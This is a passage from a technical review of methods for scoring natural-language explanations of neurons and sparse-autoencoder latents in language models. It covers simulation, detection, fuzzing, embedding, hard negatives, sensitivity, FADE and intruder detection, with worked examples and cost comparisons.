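The oldest of these tests is *simulation*. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each neuron from the text excerpts that activated it most, then used the explanation to guess the neuron's activation on every token of the test excerpts. The score is the Pearson correlation between the guessed and real activations.

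Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, also describe a more demanding version called ablation scoring. It replaces the neuron's activations with the guesses while GPT-2 is running and measures how much GPT-2's next-token predictions change:

ablation score = 1 − D(guesses) / D(average),

where D(guesses) is the average change in the predictions and D(average) is the change when the neuron's average activation replaces the real values. Perfect guesses score 1, and guesses no better than a constant score 0. This is expensive to compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

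Few of the explanations did well (section 1). According to OpenAI's summary of the same title, over 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8. Even high scores could be misleading. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 scored as best explained. Their explanations had a precision of only 0.64 in predicting where the neurons fire, so more than a third of the predicted firings were wrong. One possible reason, from section 2, is that correlation behaves much like recall when half of the test cases come from the highest activations.

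### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues think an explanation should work as a yes-or-no classifier for whether a feature fires. They argue that SAE latents are so sparse that a yes-or-no prediction could capture most of the variance in their activations.

This depends on more than sparsity. Suppose a latent's activations have mean μ and standard deviation τ when it fires. If it fires rarely, a perfect yes-or-no prediction accounts for a share

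μ² / (μ² + τ²)

of the variance. The share is 80% if τ is half of μ, but only 50% if the two are equal, however rare the latent is. For latents whose activations vary widely, a yes-or-no test therefore ignores a lot of what simulation tries to predict.

In *detection*, the judge reads the explanation with five unmarked passages at a time and answers one or zero for each. The score is the share of correct answers. Half of the passages make the latent fire, so guessing scores about 0.5.

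In *fuzzing*, each passage has some marked tokens, and the judge decides whether all of them fit the explanation. In the correct cases, the marks are on tokens where the latent fires. There are two ways to make the incorrect cases:

- In its 2024 post, EleutherAI took passages in which the latent fires and marked the wrong tokens.
- Neuronpedia, a website that publishes explanations of SAE latents, describes a version that marks random tokens in passages where the latent doesn't fire.

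A judge can often reject the second kind of incorrect case because the whole passage is about something else. Rejecting the first kind requires identifying which token within a suitable passage makes the latent fire. EleutherAI found that its judge completely failed to recognise the wrongly marked passages, and suspected the task was too hard for the model. A high fuzzing score from the second version is therefore weaker evidence that the explanation identifies the right token.

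### One passage in three tests

Paulo and colleagues describe a latent that fires on "plus" in the passage "the cost of the unit itself, plus installation and construction costs". Its explanation is about logical operators and conjunctions, including words that add or contrast information. The wrongly marked case below is invented.

| Test | What the judge reads | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
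| Simulation | The passage, token by token | How active is the latent on each token? | Active on "plus", zero elsewhere |
| Detection | The unmarked passage | Does the latent fire anywhere in it? | Yes |
| Fuzzing, correctly marked | The passage with "plus" marked | Does the marked token fit the explanation? | Yes |
| Fuzzing, wrongly marked | The passage with "installation" marked | Does the marked token fit the explanation? | No |

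The judge got the simulation right for this passage, and the explanation's overall simulation score was 0.73. Detection is awkward with this kind of explanation because most 32-token passages contain a conjunction, so a judge that took the explanation literally would answer yes nearly every time.

Another latent shows this problem. It fires on "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because Magento…", and its explanation describes verbs that link a subject to additional information, often in a formal tone. The explanation is specific enough about the tokens but too vague about their contexts, so it scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection.

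Fuzzing can also fail to detect that an explanation is too broad. The passage about costs contains "and", a conjunction that doesn't make the latent fire. If the wrong mark fell on "and", the explanation would make the judge more likely to accept it. But a randomly placed mark will usually fall on another word, so the test seldom reveals the mistake.

Simulation is harder because the judge has to find the active tokens without help. For a latent that responds to web addresses with query parameters, the explanation scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. In fuzzing, the judge only has to recognise that the marked text is part of a web address, while in simulation it has to work out which parts of the address make the latent fire.

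### Scores that don't ask for an answer

*Embedding scoring* treats the explanation as a search query. A small model converts the explanation and each passage into vectors, and the cosine similarity between the two vectors ranks the passages. The score is the AUROC of that ranking. Paulo and colleagues used a model with 400 million parameters and found that one with 7 billion didn't improve the scores much.

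The embedding score mostly measures whether the explanation and the passage have similar subject matter. The explanation of the "plus" latent had an embedding score of 0.43, below chance, because a sentence about building costs doesn't resemble a description of conjunctions. A latent whose explanation mentions words for movement and progression had an embedding score of 0.74 but a simulation score of 0.04. Many of the passages where it fired did mention motion, but the judge picked the wrong tokens.

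*Surprisal scoring* measures whether the explanation makes a passage easier to predict. If x is the passage, z the explanation and z₀ the uninformative text "Various unrelated sentences", a language model computes

log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀).

The difference should be larger for passages where the latent fires, and the score is again an AUROC. Paulo and colleagues think their version needs improvement because it agrees least with the other scores.

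*Intervention scoring* applies to a latent's effect on the model's output. The researchers amplify the latent while the model writes a few tokens, and a second model estimates how probable the explanation is given the resulting text. With z as the explanation, the score is the average of

log p(z | text with the latent amplified) − log p(z | ordinary text).

A very strong intervention can force the model to produce the same words every time, which makes its effect trivial to explain. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions only at equal strength, measured by how much they change the model's next-token probabilities. They also write the explanations differently, by showing the explainer which tokens the intervention makes more probable.

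One latent in Gemma-2-9B makes the model produce words about reputation, but the inputs that activate it have no simple description. Its detection score was 0.6. Across latents in the same layer, fuzzing scores had a slight negative correlation with intervention scores. So a latent with a poor detection or fuzzing score may still have an effect that is easy to describe.

### What each test detects and costs

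The costs below are for scoring 100,000 latents with 100 passages each. All except the embedding cost are based on using Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, at the prices Paulo and colleagues used.

| Test | Output | Metric | Chance level | What it depends on | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, one token at a time | A number per token | Pearson correlation | 0 | Activation strength and exact token | $18,700 |
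| Simulation, all tokens at once | A number per token | Pearson correlation | 0 | Activation strength and exact token | $3,600 |
| Fuzzing | Yes or no per marked passage | Accuracy | 0.5 | Marked tokens and their passage | $676 |
| Detection | Yes or no per passage | Accuracy | 0.5 | Passage only | $588 |
| Embedding | A similarity per passage | AUROC | 0.5 | Passage only, mainly its subject | About $50 |

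Prices soon go out of date, but the differences in cost between methods come mostly from the number of tokens they use. Detection uses about 17,000 input tokens and 240 output tokens per latent. Simulating one token at a time uses 497,000 input tokens and 47,000 output tokens. Simulating all tokens at once is cheaper, but the evaluator needs the probabilities that the judge assigns to tokens in its prompt, and providers of the leading closed models didn't make these available.

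With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, detection cost $5,500 and token-by-token simulation cost $219,100. Paulo and colleagues suggest quickly filtering out bad explanations with embedding scores, and running both detection and fuzzing when possible.

### Separating the latent, the explanation and the judge

A researcher can find out how much each part contributes by changing it and keeping the others fixed. The table gives median scores from several such comparisons by Paulo and colleagues. The standard set-up uses the SAE with 131,000 latents, and Llama 3.1 70B as both explainer and judge.

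| Change from the standard set-up | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Explainer: Llama 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Explainer: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Explainer: a human | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Judge: Llama 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Judge: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Features: SAE with 16,000 latents | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Features: the 32 most active neurons per token | 0.62 | 0.59 |
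| Explanation: a random one | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The smaller judge lowers the fuzzing score by 0.06, twice as much as the smaller SAE does. If two studies use different judges, the difference between their scores may therefore come from the judges rather than the SAEs. The paper reports exactly the same medians and quartiles for Llama 8B as explainer and as judge. That would be a surprising coincidence, so one set of numbers may be a copying error.

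Explanations by Llama 70B, Claude and a human scored about equally well, although the human explained only 100 latents. A stronger explainer may therefore not help much. The remaining errors could come from latents that are hard to describe briefly or from the judge, and these comparisons can't show which.

The neurons did much worse than the latents with the same explainer and judge, so the features themselves make a large difference. Bills and colleagues had already shown this in a more extreme way by starting from random directions in one layer of GPT-2 XL, then alternating between explaining a direction and adjusting it to better match the guessed activations. Atkinson and Feucht report that the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. However, the score is not an independent test of a feature if it guided the search for that feature.

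### The explanation score in SAEBench

SAEBench uses a small version of detection. Karvonen and colleagues have the language model GPT-4o mini explain and judge 1,000 latents per SAE, which takes about nine minutes. Each latent has a test set of 14 passages: two with its highest activations, two sampled with probability proportional to activation, and ten random ones. The score is the judge's accuracy on these passages.

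*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the suite to 90 SAEs and describes the procedure in more detail. Each passage is a window of 21 tokens. The explainer reads 15 windows from outside the test set, ten with top activations and five sampled with weighting by activation, with the firing tokens marked. The judge then reads the 14 test windows, unmarked and in random order, and lists those where it predicts the latent will fire, or answers "None". A latent counts as firing in a window if its activation on any token exceeds 1% of its highest recorded value. Wang and colleagues call the score "average precision" in their main text, but their formula is for accuracy, not the average precision defined in section 2.

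Scores look higher than one might expect because ten of the 14 passages are random. If the latent doesn't fire on any of those ten, a judge that always answers "None" scores 10/14, or 0.71. An explanation that lets the judge identify only two of the four firing passages, with no false alarms, scores 0.86, slightly above the average of 0.839 in Chanin's repeated runs (see section 4).

Ten random passages are also usually too few to show that an explanation is too broad. For the explanation "the word stop" in section 2, ten random non-firing passages would contain no false alarm about 91% of the time.

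For latents that fire often, some of the random passages will be positive cases. If a latent has an independent 1% chance of firing on each token, it will fire at least once in about 19% of 21-token windows, or roughly two of the ten random passages. Real firings tend to cluster, which would lower this number. The share of positive cases still varies between latents, so the same accuracy can mean different things for a common latent and a rare one.

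### Explaining from strong or varied examples

If the explainer is given only passages from the latent's highest activations, its explanation may leave out what the latent does at lower ones. Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the passages, using more than 500 latents. The table gives the median scores.

| Passages shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
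| Highest activations | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random firing passages | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each band of strength | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

These differences are small compared with those between latents, since scores for the middle half of the latents span about 0.2 in each column. Explanations written from the passages with the highest activations were better at rejecting passages where the latent doesn't fire, but they missed more of the weak firings. They did best on embedding scoring, possibly because they tend to name a clear subject. The best way of choosing passages therefore depends on which of the three tests is used.

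The choice of examples can matter much more for individual latents. When the explainer saw only the highest activations of one latent, it described a buffer, something that separates or protects, whether in chemistry, computing or a physical barrier. When it saw examples from the whole range of activations, it also mentioned "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The second explanation raised the fuzzing score from 0.80 to 0.95 and the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. It also makes the latent look less meaningful, because firing on both chemical buffers and Buffy suggests that the latent responds at least partly to the letters "buff".

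A latent for food showed the opposite pattern. The explainer described food, meals and leftovers when given examples from the highest activations, and this explanation scored 0.89 on both tests. It wrote a vague sentence about words that come before or after prepositions and articles when given examples from the whole range, and that explanation scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection. The examples with weaker activations seem to have made the connection to food harder to detect.

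The best choice of passages to show the explainer also depends on the test. EleutherAI, which had also found that varied examples generally work better, pointed out that explanations should score higher when the explainer's passages resemble the test passages. Paulo and colleagues drew their firing test passages evenly from all ten bands, which favours explanations written from a similar spread. This is a reasonable test because each band contains a tenth of the firings, so the result reflects how the latent usually behaves.

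SAEBench uses mostly high activations, both to generate an explanation and to test it. Ten of the 15 passages that the explainer reads are top activations, and so are two of the four passages selected for the test because the latent fires on them. The remaining passages in both sets are weighted towards high values. The narrow explanation of the "buff" latent might therefore score well on SAEBench if the passages about Buffy activate the latent only weakly.

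Showing the explainer more passages helps up to a point. The median detection score rose from 0.71 with ten passages to 0.74 with 40, and was 0.73 with 60. Asking the explainer to reason step by step didn't improve the scores noticeably. Neither strong nor varied examples work best for every latent, so an evaluator can generate an explanation from each, keep the one that predicts better, and score it again on passages not used to choose it.

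## Choosing test cases that expose broad, narrow and shared explanations

Most of the tests in the previous section draw at least some of their negative cases at random from ordinary text. Nearly all of these passages are unrelated to the feature, so they seldom reveal that an explanation is too broad (see section 2). To find a particular fault, an evaluator needs passages on which that fault leads to a wrong answer.

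| Fault | Test case that reveals it |
|---|---|
| The explanation is too broad | A passage that fits the explanation but doesn't make the feature fire |
| The explanation is too narrow | A firing passage that the explanation leaves out |
| The feature misses cases of its own concept | New text that resembles the feature's firing examples |
| Several features have the same explanation | A passage on which one of them fires and a similar one doesn't |

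### Hard negatives for broad explanations

A *hard negative* is a passage that resembles the firing passages but doesn't make the feature fire, such as a sentence about a bus stop for the "stop" feature. The hypothetical data in section 2 contained 900 non-firing passages with the word "stop". The table shows the accuracy of the three explanations on a half-and-half test, first with negatives drawn from all non-firing text and then from those 900 only. It assumes that the good explanation's ten false alarms are among the 900.

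| Explanation | Random negatives | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.950 | 0.944 |
| Broad ("the word stop") | 0.995 | 0.500 |
| Narrow ("stop after don't") | 0.750 | 0.750 |

The broad explanation falls from first place to chance level. The narrow one is unaffected, because all its mistakes are on firing passages.

To find such passages in real text, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, select negative sentences that are similar to the positive ones. They argue that automatic explanations tend to be too broad and to ignore polysemanticity, and report that close negatives refute such explanations more effectively and expose biases in existing methods. To improve an explanation, they split it into separate components and refine it step by step.

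EleutherAI instead looked for hard negatives among passages that activate neighbouring features, meaning those with similar decoder directions. But a passage that activates a neighbour may also activate the target feature, in which case it isn't a negative. EleutherAI hadn't fully dealt with this and left the results in an appendix. Running the target feature on every candidate passage and discarding those where it fires would solve the problem.

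A language model can also write hard negatives, as Gemini did for Ma and colleagues when they tested supposed reasoning features (section 3). *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example for a feature that is supposed to detect backtracking, which means abandoning one plan for another. "Please wait by the entrance" contains "wait", a word typical of backtracking, but no change of plan. Nobody has to label such a sentence in advance, since the feature's activation shows whether it is a negative.

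A score on hard negatives is not an estimate of performance on ordinary text, because the evaluator decides how hard they are. The two can be connected if the evaluator knows what share h of all non-firing text is hard. With separate false-positive rates for hard and easy negatives, the overall rate is

f = h · f_hard + (1 − h) · f_easy.

For the broad explanation, h is 900 / 99,900, f_hard is 1 and f_easy is 0, so f is 0.009. The base-rate formula in section 2 then gives a precision of 0.10 again. A test with 50 hard and 50 random negatives can therefore detect the fault and still give a usable estimate of precision.

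A false alarm sometimes reflects a flaw in the latent rather than in the explanation. The latent in section 1 fires on all mammals except pigs, so a search for hard negatives would probably find passages about pigs, and a judge given the explanation "mammals" would wrongly predict that the latent fires on them. One could make the explanation more precise, or say that the latent is a poor detector of mammals.

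### Features that miss cases of their own concept

The obvious way to find missed cases is to have a language model write text that fits the explanation, then check whether the text activates the feature. EleutherAI tried this with ten sentences per explanation, and for many explanations none of the sentences activated the feature. EleutherAI couldn't tell whether the model had written poor examples or the explanations had left out necessary context.

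*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) evaluates features without using explanations. It defines *feature sensitivity* as the probability that a feature fires on text similar to its firing examples, and measures it in four steps.

1. *Collect examples.* They search 2 million tokens for firing passages and keep 15 per feature: ten with the highest activations and five sampled with probability weighted by activation. Each contains the firing token and ten tokens on either side.
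2. *Write new text.* GPT-4.1 mini reads the examples and writes ten similar texts in one response. In early trials, adding an automatic explanation to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some explanations were too general.
3. *Run the model* on the new texts and record whether the feature fires.
4. *Compute the score*, which is the share of the ten texts on which it fires.

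A low score means little if the new texts don't resemble the examples, so Tian and colleagues gave human annotators 102 texts, each next to several firing examples of one feature, without revealing where the text came from. Of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their feature, the annotators rated 79% as indistinguishable from the examples and only one as unrelated. They rated 83% of the 24 real firing examples as indistinguishable, and all 16 texts written for other features as unrelated or weakly related. At least one of the researchers helped with the ratings, and the check covered only features with high explanation scores, but it is good evidence that most of the failures were due to the features rather than to poorly matched texts. The new texts also weren't copies, since they shared a run of five or more tokens with a firing example slightly less often than two firing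 examples did with each other (3.1% against 3.7%).

The main experiment used an SAE with about 1 million latents for the language model Gemma 2 2B. Most latents did well. Among the 1,347 whose explanations scored at least 0.9 on SAEBench's test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less and 23 had 0.2 or less. Tian and colleagues call this "many", though it is only 6% and 2% of the group. With only ten texts per latent, some of the 82 may also have scored low by chance. If the texts were independent, a latent with a true sensitivity of 0.7 would score 0.5 or lower about 15% of the time, but it would almost never score 0.2. Sensitivity had a correlation of only 0.24 with the explanation score, so a latent with a good explanation score still needs a separate sensitivity test.

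Sensitivity fell as SAEs grew. For Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with 1 million. The decline remained after the researchers controlled for how often latents fire. It also appeared in seven types of smaller SAE, including Matryoshka SAEs, which were designed to avoid the problems of large dictionaries. Feature absorption (see section 1) could explain at least part of the decline, since larger dictionaries have more specialised latents that can fire in place of general ones.

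These averages leave out many latents. Tian and colleagues excluded latents with fewer than 15 firing examples and those that often stopped firing when the passage was shortened to 21 tokens. This removed 51% of latents at the smaller SAE size and 79% at the larger one. The average for the larger SAEs therefore covers only about a fifth of their latents, which fire more often and depend less on long contexts, and nobody knows how the rest would score.

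### One explanation for many features

An explanation can be accurate and still fail to identify a feature, because it may describe other features equally well. McCann (2026) calls this *descriptive collision* in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, which analyzes labels that researchers wrote by hand for 722 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B and the smaller Pythia 70M.

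The researchers used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features at 18 locations in the two models. The average label covers 3.07 features, but the group sizes McCann lists imply that a randomly chosen feature's label covers more than 20 on average, because a few large groups contain so many of the features.

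McCann also measures how much a label narrows down the choice. Identifying one of 722 features takes log₂ 722, or 9.5 bits of information. A label shared by n features leaves log₂ n bits unresolved, so the average left over is

Σ (n / 722) · log₂ n = 2.85 bits,

where the sum runs over all labels. This is equivalent to having to choose between about seven equally likely features.

The 82.1% figure probably doesn't apply to a typical dictionary. Almost all the most common labels in this collection concern grammatical number or gender, a small area where similar features are to be expected. More than half of the repeated labels also occur in more than one layer, where the model may be carrying the same information forward. McCann accepts that such collisions may be harmless. Other collisions are not, because features with the same label can behave differently. According to the researchers'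 notes, some "plural nouns" features respond mainly in algebra, some respond mainly in scientific text, and some predict words such as "are". McCann expects machine-written explanations to collide even more but hasn't measured this. Counting exact matches would also miss explanations that differ only in wording.

Detection can't reveal the problem because it tests one feature at a time. McCann proposes a *discrimination score* that compares each feature f with similar ones:

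1. Record where every feature fires in a reference collection of texts.
2. Find the k features whose firing overlaps most with that of f, using IoU (also called Jaccard similarity).
3. For each of these neighbours g, sample m pairs of texts. In each pair, f but not g fires on one text, and g but not f fires on the other.
4. Give a judge the explanation of f and ask how probable it is that the feature fires on each text.
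5. Compute the share of pairs in which the text that activates f gets the higher probability, and average over the neighbours.

Suppose feature f fires on plural nouns in algebra and feature g fires on plural nouns in biology. Given the explanation "plural nouns" for f, the judge can only guess which text activates f, so the score should be about 0.5. The explanation "plural nouns in algebra" should raise the score to nearly 1. McCann's formula gives no credit for ties, so a judge that assigns both texts the same probability would score 0. Counting ties as half, as AUROC does, would give 0.5.

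The score can't compare a feature with a neighbour that fires only where the feature does. For example, if f responds to animals and g to dogs, there may be no text on which g fires without f. The method also needs 64 judgements per feature when k = 8 and m = 4. McCann proposed it but didn't run it on any features.

McCann also suggests a cheaper correction, which divides the detection score by the number of features that share the explanation:

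adjusted score = detection score / number of features with that explanation.

This needs no further calls to the judge, but it gives strange results. If 101 features share the explanation "plural nouns" and it has a detection score of 0.95 for one of them, the adjusted score is 0.009. A meaningless explanation that no other feature has would keep its chance score of 0.5. Even an explanation shared by only two features would drop from 0.95 to 0.475, below the meaningless one. Adding a different irrelevant word to each explanation would avoid the penalty, and labelling another layer of the model could lower the scores of features in layers that hadn't changed. It seems better to report the number of features that share an explanation next to the unadjusted detection score.

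### Separating a bad explanation from a bad feature

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses four scores to diagnose why an explanation and a feature don't match. All four start from the explanation and treat the feature as a detector for the concept it describes.

- *Clarity.* A language model writes texts from the explanation, and the score measures how far the feature's activations on them exceed those on random real text.
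- *Responsiveness.* A language model rates real passages as clearly containing the concept, partly containing it or not containing it. After dropping the partial cases, the score measures how far the feature's activations are higher when the concept is present.
- *Purity.* This uses the same rated passages but measures whether the strongest activations occur only with the concept.
- *Faithfulness.* The researchers strengthen, weaken or reverse the feature while the model writes, and measure how much more often the concept appears in the output than when the feature is set to zero.

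Clarity and responsiveness both equal |2 × AUROC − 1|, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The absolute value allows for neurons that represent a concept by a negative activation. (The published formula again omits ties. Taken literally, it would give a perfect score to a latent that is zero on every text.)

Purity is the average precision from section 2, with passages ranked by the feature's activation and the concept ratings taken as the truth. Suppose 10 of 500 rated passages contain the concept. A polysemantic feature activates equally strongly on these 10 and on 10 passages about something else, and is zero on the other 480. Its AUROC is (480 + 5) / 490 = 0.99, which gives a responsiveness of 0.98. The only threshold that separates the 20 active passages from the rest gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 10/20, so purity is 0.50. The second meaning therefore lowers responsiveness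 only from 1 to 0.98, but lowers purity from 1 to 0.50.

Different faults produce different combinations of scores. One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its explanation was "belt". Texts about belts didn't activate it, so clarity was low, while responsiveness and purity were high. The feature was fine, but the explanation wasn't specific enough. For another feature, the explanation captured the main concept but purity was low. Puri and colleagues read this as a sign that the feature is polysemantic.

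Purity and clarity don't fully separate faults in the feature from faults in its explanation. Purity depends on both, and Puri and colleagues accept that a feature with two unrelated meanings can score well if its explanation covers both meanings. Low clarity may reflect a poor explanation, or a feature that fails to fire on good examples. The sensitivity test can help identify the cause. If a feature fires on text written from its examples but not on text written from its explanation, the explanation is probably at fault.

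The averages below are for SAEs of two sizes in one layer of Gemma 2 2B. For each size, Puri and colleagues compared the explanations published on Neuronpedia with their own.

| Latents | Explanations | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 16,000 | Puri and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 65,000 | Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
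| 65,000 | Puri and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

Better explanations raised all three scores with the same SAEs, so the old explanations were partly responsible for the low scores. But Puri and colleagues used FADE to refine their prompts, which gives their explanations some advantage. They suspect that larger SAEs score lower because finer divisions of concepts are harder to describe precisely. Declining sensitivity could contribute, but Tian and colleagues found average sensitivity above 0.9 for SAEs with 65,000 latents, so it probably isn't the main reason for such low clarity. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different layers and selections of latents.

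FADE also shows that a good score on an older test can guarantee little. Puri and colleagues took explanations of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and selected the 10% with the best simulation scores. These explanations were only slightly above the average for all the neurons in clarity and responsiveness, and below average in purity.

Like any average precision, purity depends on the share of positive cases. Puri and colleagues rate 500 passages per feature, 50 of them from the highest activations, so this share differs from that in ordinary text and varies between features. GPT-4o mini, the rater in most of their experiments, is also imperfect. Its ratings matched those of the larger GPT-4o on only 79% of the passages that GPT-4o rated as clearly containing the concept.

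### Why recent scores use a harmonic mean

Two studies from September 2026 combine a score for coverage, c, with a score for rejection, r, by taking their harmonic mean:

score = 2cr / (c + r).

In Wang and colleagues' version, a judge reads an explanation and eight passages, four on which the feature fires and four on which it doesn't. Coverage is the share of firing passages the judge accepts, and rejection is the share of non-firing passages it turns down. The table compares the harmonic mean of the two with their ordinary average for invented results.

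| Result | Coverage | Rejection | Average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts everything | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Judge accepts nothing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Broad explanation | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Narrow explanation | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Equal errors of both kinds | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A judge that always answers no gets a harmonic mean of 0, compared with 0.71 on SAEBench's accuracy test. But the harmonic mean doesn't correct for easy negatives. On random negatives, the explanation "the word stop" has a coverage of 1 and a rejection of 0.991, so its harmonic mean is 0.995.

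*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write harder negative examples. The model uses an explanation to write prompts that should activate the feature, along with *boundary prompts*, which are close in meaning but fall outside the explanation. Coverage is the share of the first group that activates the feature, and rejection is the share of boundary prompts that does not. An explanation passes only if both are at least 0.8.

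The two versions use the same formula, but a low value indicates a different fault in each. Wang and colleagues start from the feature's activations and ask the judge to predict them, so a narrow explanation lowers coverage and a broad one lowers rejection. Liu and colleagues start from the explanation and test whether prompts activate the feature. If the explanation is "the word stop", many matching prompts won't activate the feature, so a broad explanation lowers coverage. If it is "stop after don't", a boundary prompt with "won't stop" will activate the feature, so a narrow explanation lowers rejection.

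They also average differently. Wang and colleagues compute the harmonic mean for each feature and then average over features, while Liu and colleagues average coverage and rejection over features first and then take the harmonic mean. If half the features had coverage 1 and rejection 0, and the other half the reverse, the first method would give 0 and the second 0.5. On 100 latents, Liu and colleagues report a score of 91.4% for DAFI, their system for writing explanations, and 78.3% for SAGE, an earlier system. DAFI uses this score to revise its explanations for up to ten rounds, so the 91.4% isn't an independent test of those explanations.

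### What generated text leaves out

EleutherAI objected that a language model may write about only part of a concept, a problem for every test that uses generated text. Asked for sentences with the word "stop", the model might mostly write "don't stop". If eight of ten sentences contained "don't stop" and the feature fired on those eight, the broad explanation would get a coverage of 0.8, even though the feature fires on only a tenth of the passages with "stop" in the hypothetical data.

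Narrow explanations benefit even more reliably from being tested on generated sentences. Every sentence written from "stop after don't" should activate the feature, so this explanation gets perfect coverage and ties with one that also mentions "won't". Only a boundary prompt with "won't stop" can separate them. If one boundary prompt in ten contains it, the narrow explanation has a rejection of 0.9 and a harmonic mean of 0.95. It passes Liu and colleagues' threshold of 0.8 for both coverage and rejection, but misses half the passages that activate the feature. FADE is less affected by this problem because only its clarity metric depends on generated passages, while responsiveness and purity use real ones.

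The sensitivity test has a similar limitation. Tian and colleagues introduce it by asking whether a feature for harmful requests fires on all of them. But if the feature fires only on questions about weapons, all 15 examples will be about weapons, and so will the new texts. Its sensitivity could be close to 1 even if it doesn't fire on any question about poison. Testing whether it fires on all harmful requests requires text that doesn't come from the feature's own examples.

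To run this kind of test for backtracking, Wang and colleagues removed the typical cue words from passages. Two SAEs trained on single tokens detected less than 5% of the backtracking, while one trained on activations averaged over longer spans of text detected 66%.

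## Judging whether a feature's examples belong together, without an explanation

A clear feature can score badly because its explanation is poor, as with the feature for "under someone's belt" in the previous section, which was explained as "belt". Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, object that any explanation-based score depends on the explainer and its prompt as well as on the feature. They also doubt that every interpretable feature has a meaning that fits into a short text. They consider a feature interpretable if a person who has seen some passages it fires on can tell new ones from passages it doesn't fire on.

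### Finding the odd one out

Their main test is *intruder detection*. The judge, a person or a language model, sees no explanation.

1. *Pick an activation strength.* They divide the latent's firings into ten equal bands, from weakest to strongest, and choose one at random.
2. *Draw four firing passages* from that band. Each has 32 tokens, with the firing tokens marked.
3. *Add an intruder.* This passage activates some other latent but not the one being tested. The marks in it are on random tokens, about as many as in the other passages.
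4. *Ask which of the five is the intruder.*
5. *Repeat.* The score is the share of correct answers, averaged over the ten bands.

A judge who guesses among n passages is right with probability 1/n, which is 0.20 for the five passages used here. With three passages, chance would be 0.33, so the raw accuracies would not be comparable with these.

The idea comes from topic models, which sort words into groups that tend to occur in the same documents. In 2009, Chang and colleagues introduced word intrusion, in which people look for the word that doesn't belong to a group. For example, they might look for the intruder among "nurse", "patient", "violin", "surgery" and "hospital". Paulo and Belrose use passages instead of words because many latents fire on several tokens in a passage.

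The researchers tested 56 latents from four SAEs trained on SmolLM2-135M and served as the human judges, typically seeing 10 to 20 sets of passages per latent. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores were usually lower than the human scores but had a rank correlation of 0.85 with them. Llama 3.1 8B averaged only 27%, so the results still depend on the judge even without an explanation. The human scores for single latents are also imprecise. With 15 sets, the score for a latent with a true accuracy of 65% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

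A high score doesn't prove that a latent has only one meaning. Suppose a latent fires equally often on two unrelated concepts, and the judge groups passages perfectly. The four firing passages split in one of three ways:

| Split between the two concepts | Probability | Chance of finding the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| All four on one concept | 1/8 | 1 |
| Three and one | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two and two | 3/8 | 1 |

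Only the three-and-one split is ambiguous, because two passages then look out of place. The expected accuracy is 0.75, higher than the human average for real latents.

### Strong and weak firings

Human accuracy was 78% in the strongest bands. Accuracy in the weakest band was up to 20 points lower than in the strongest, but still clearly above chance. For the most interpretable latents, it stayed above 75% even in the weakest band.

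Paulo and Belrose then changed the test so that all five passages activated the same latent, but one came from a different band. If a latent only indicated whether one concept was present, its strong and weak firings should look alike, and accuracy should be near 20%. With four passages from the strongest band and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one 51% of the time. With mostly weak passages and one strong one, its accuracy fell to about 13%, below chance, probably because weak firings are more varied and one of them often looks stranger than the strong passage. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of these latents can't be both on/off and monosemantic (responding to a single concept).

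### Ranking passages by similarity

Intruder detection needs a capable judge. The *example-embedding score* needs only a small model of 22 million parameters. It adapts the embedding score from section 5, with example passages in place of the explanation. The researcher takes a set of firing examples, a set of non-firing examples and two new passages, one of each kind. Each new passage q gets the score

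s(q) = average cosine similarity to the firing examples − average cosine similarity to the non-firing examples.

The result is an AUROC over many such pairs, so chance is 0.5.

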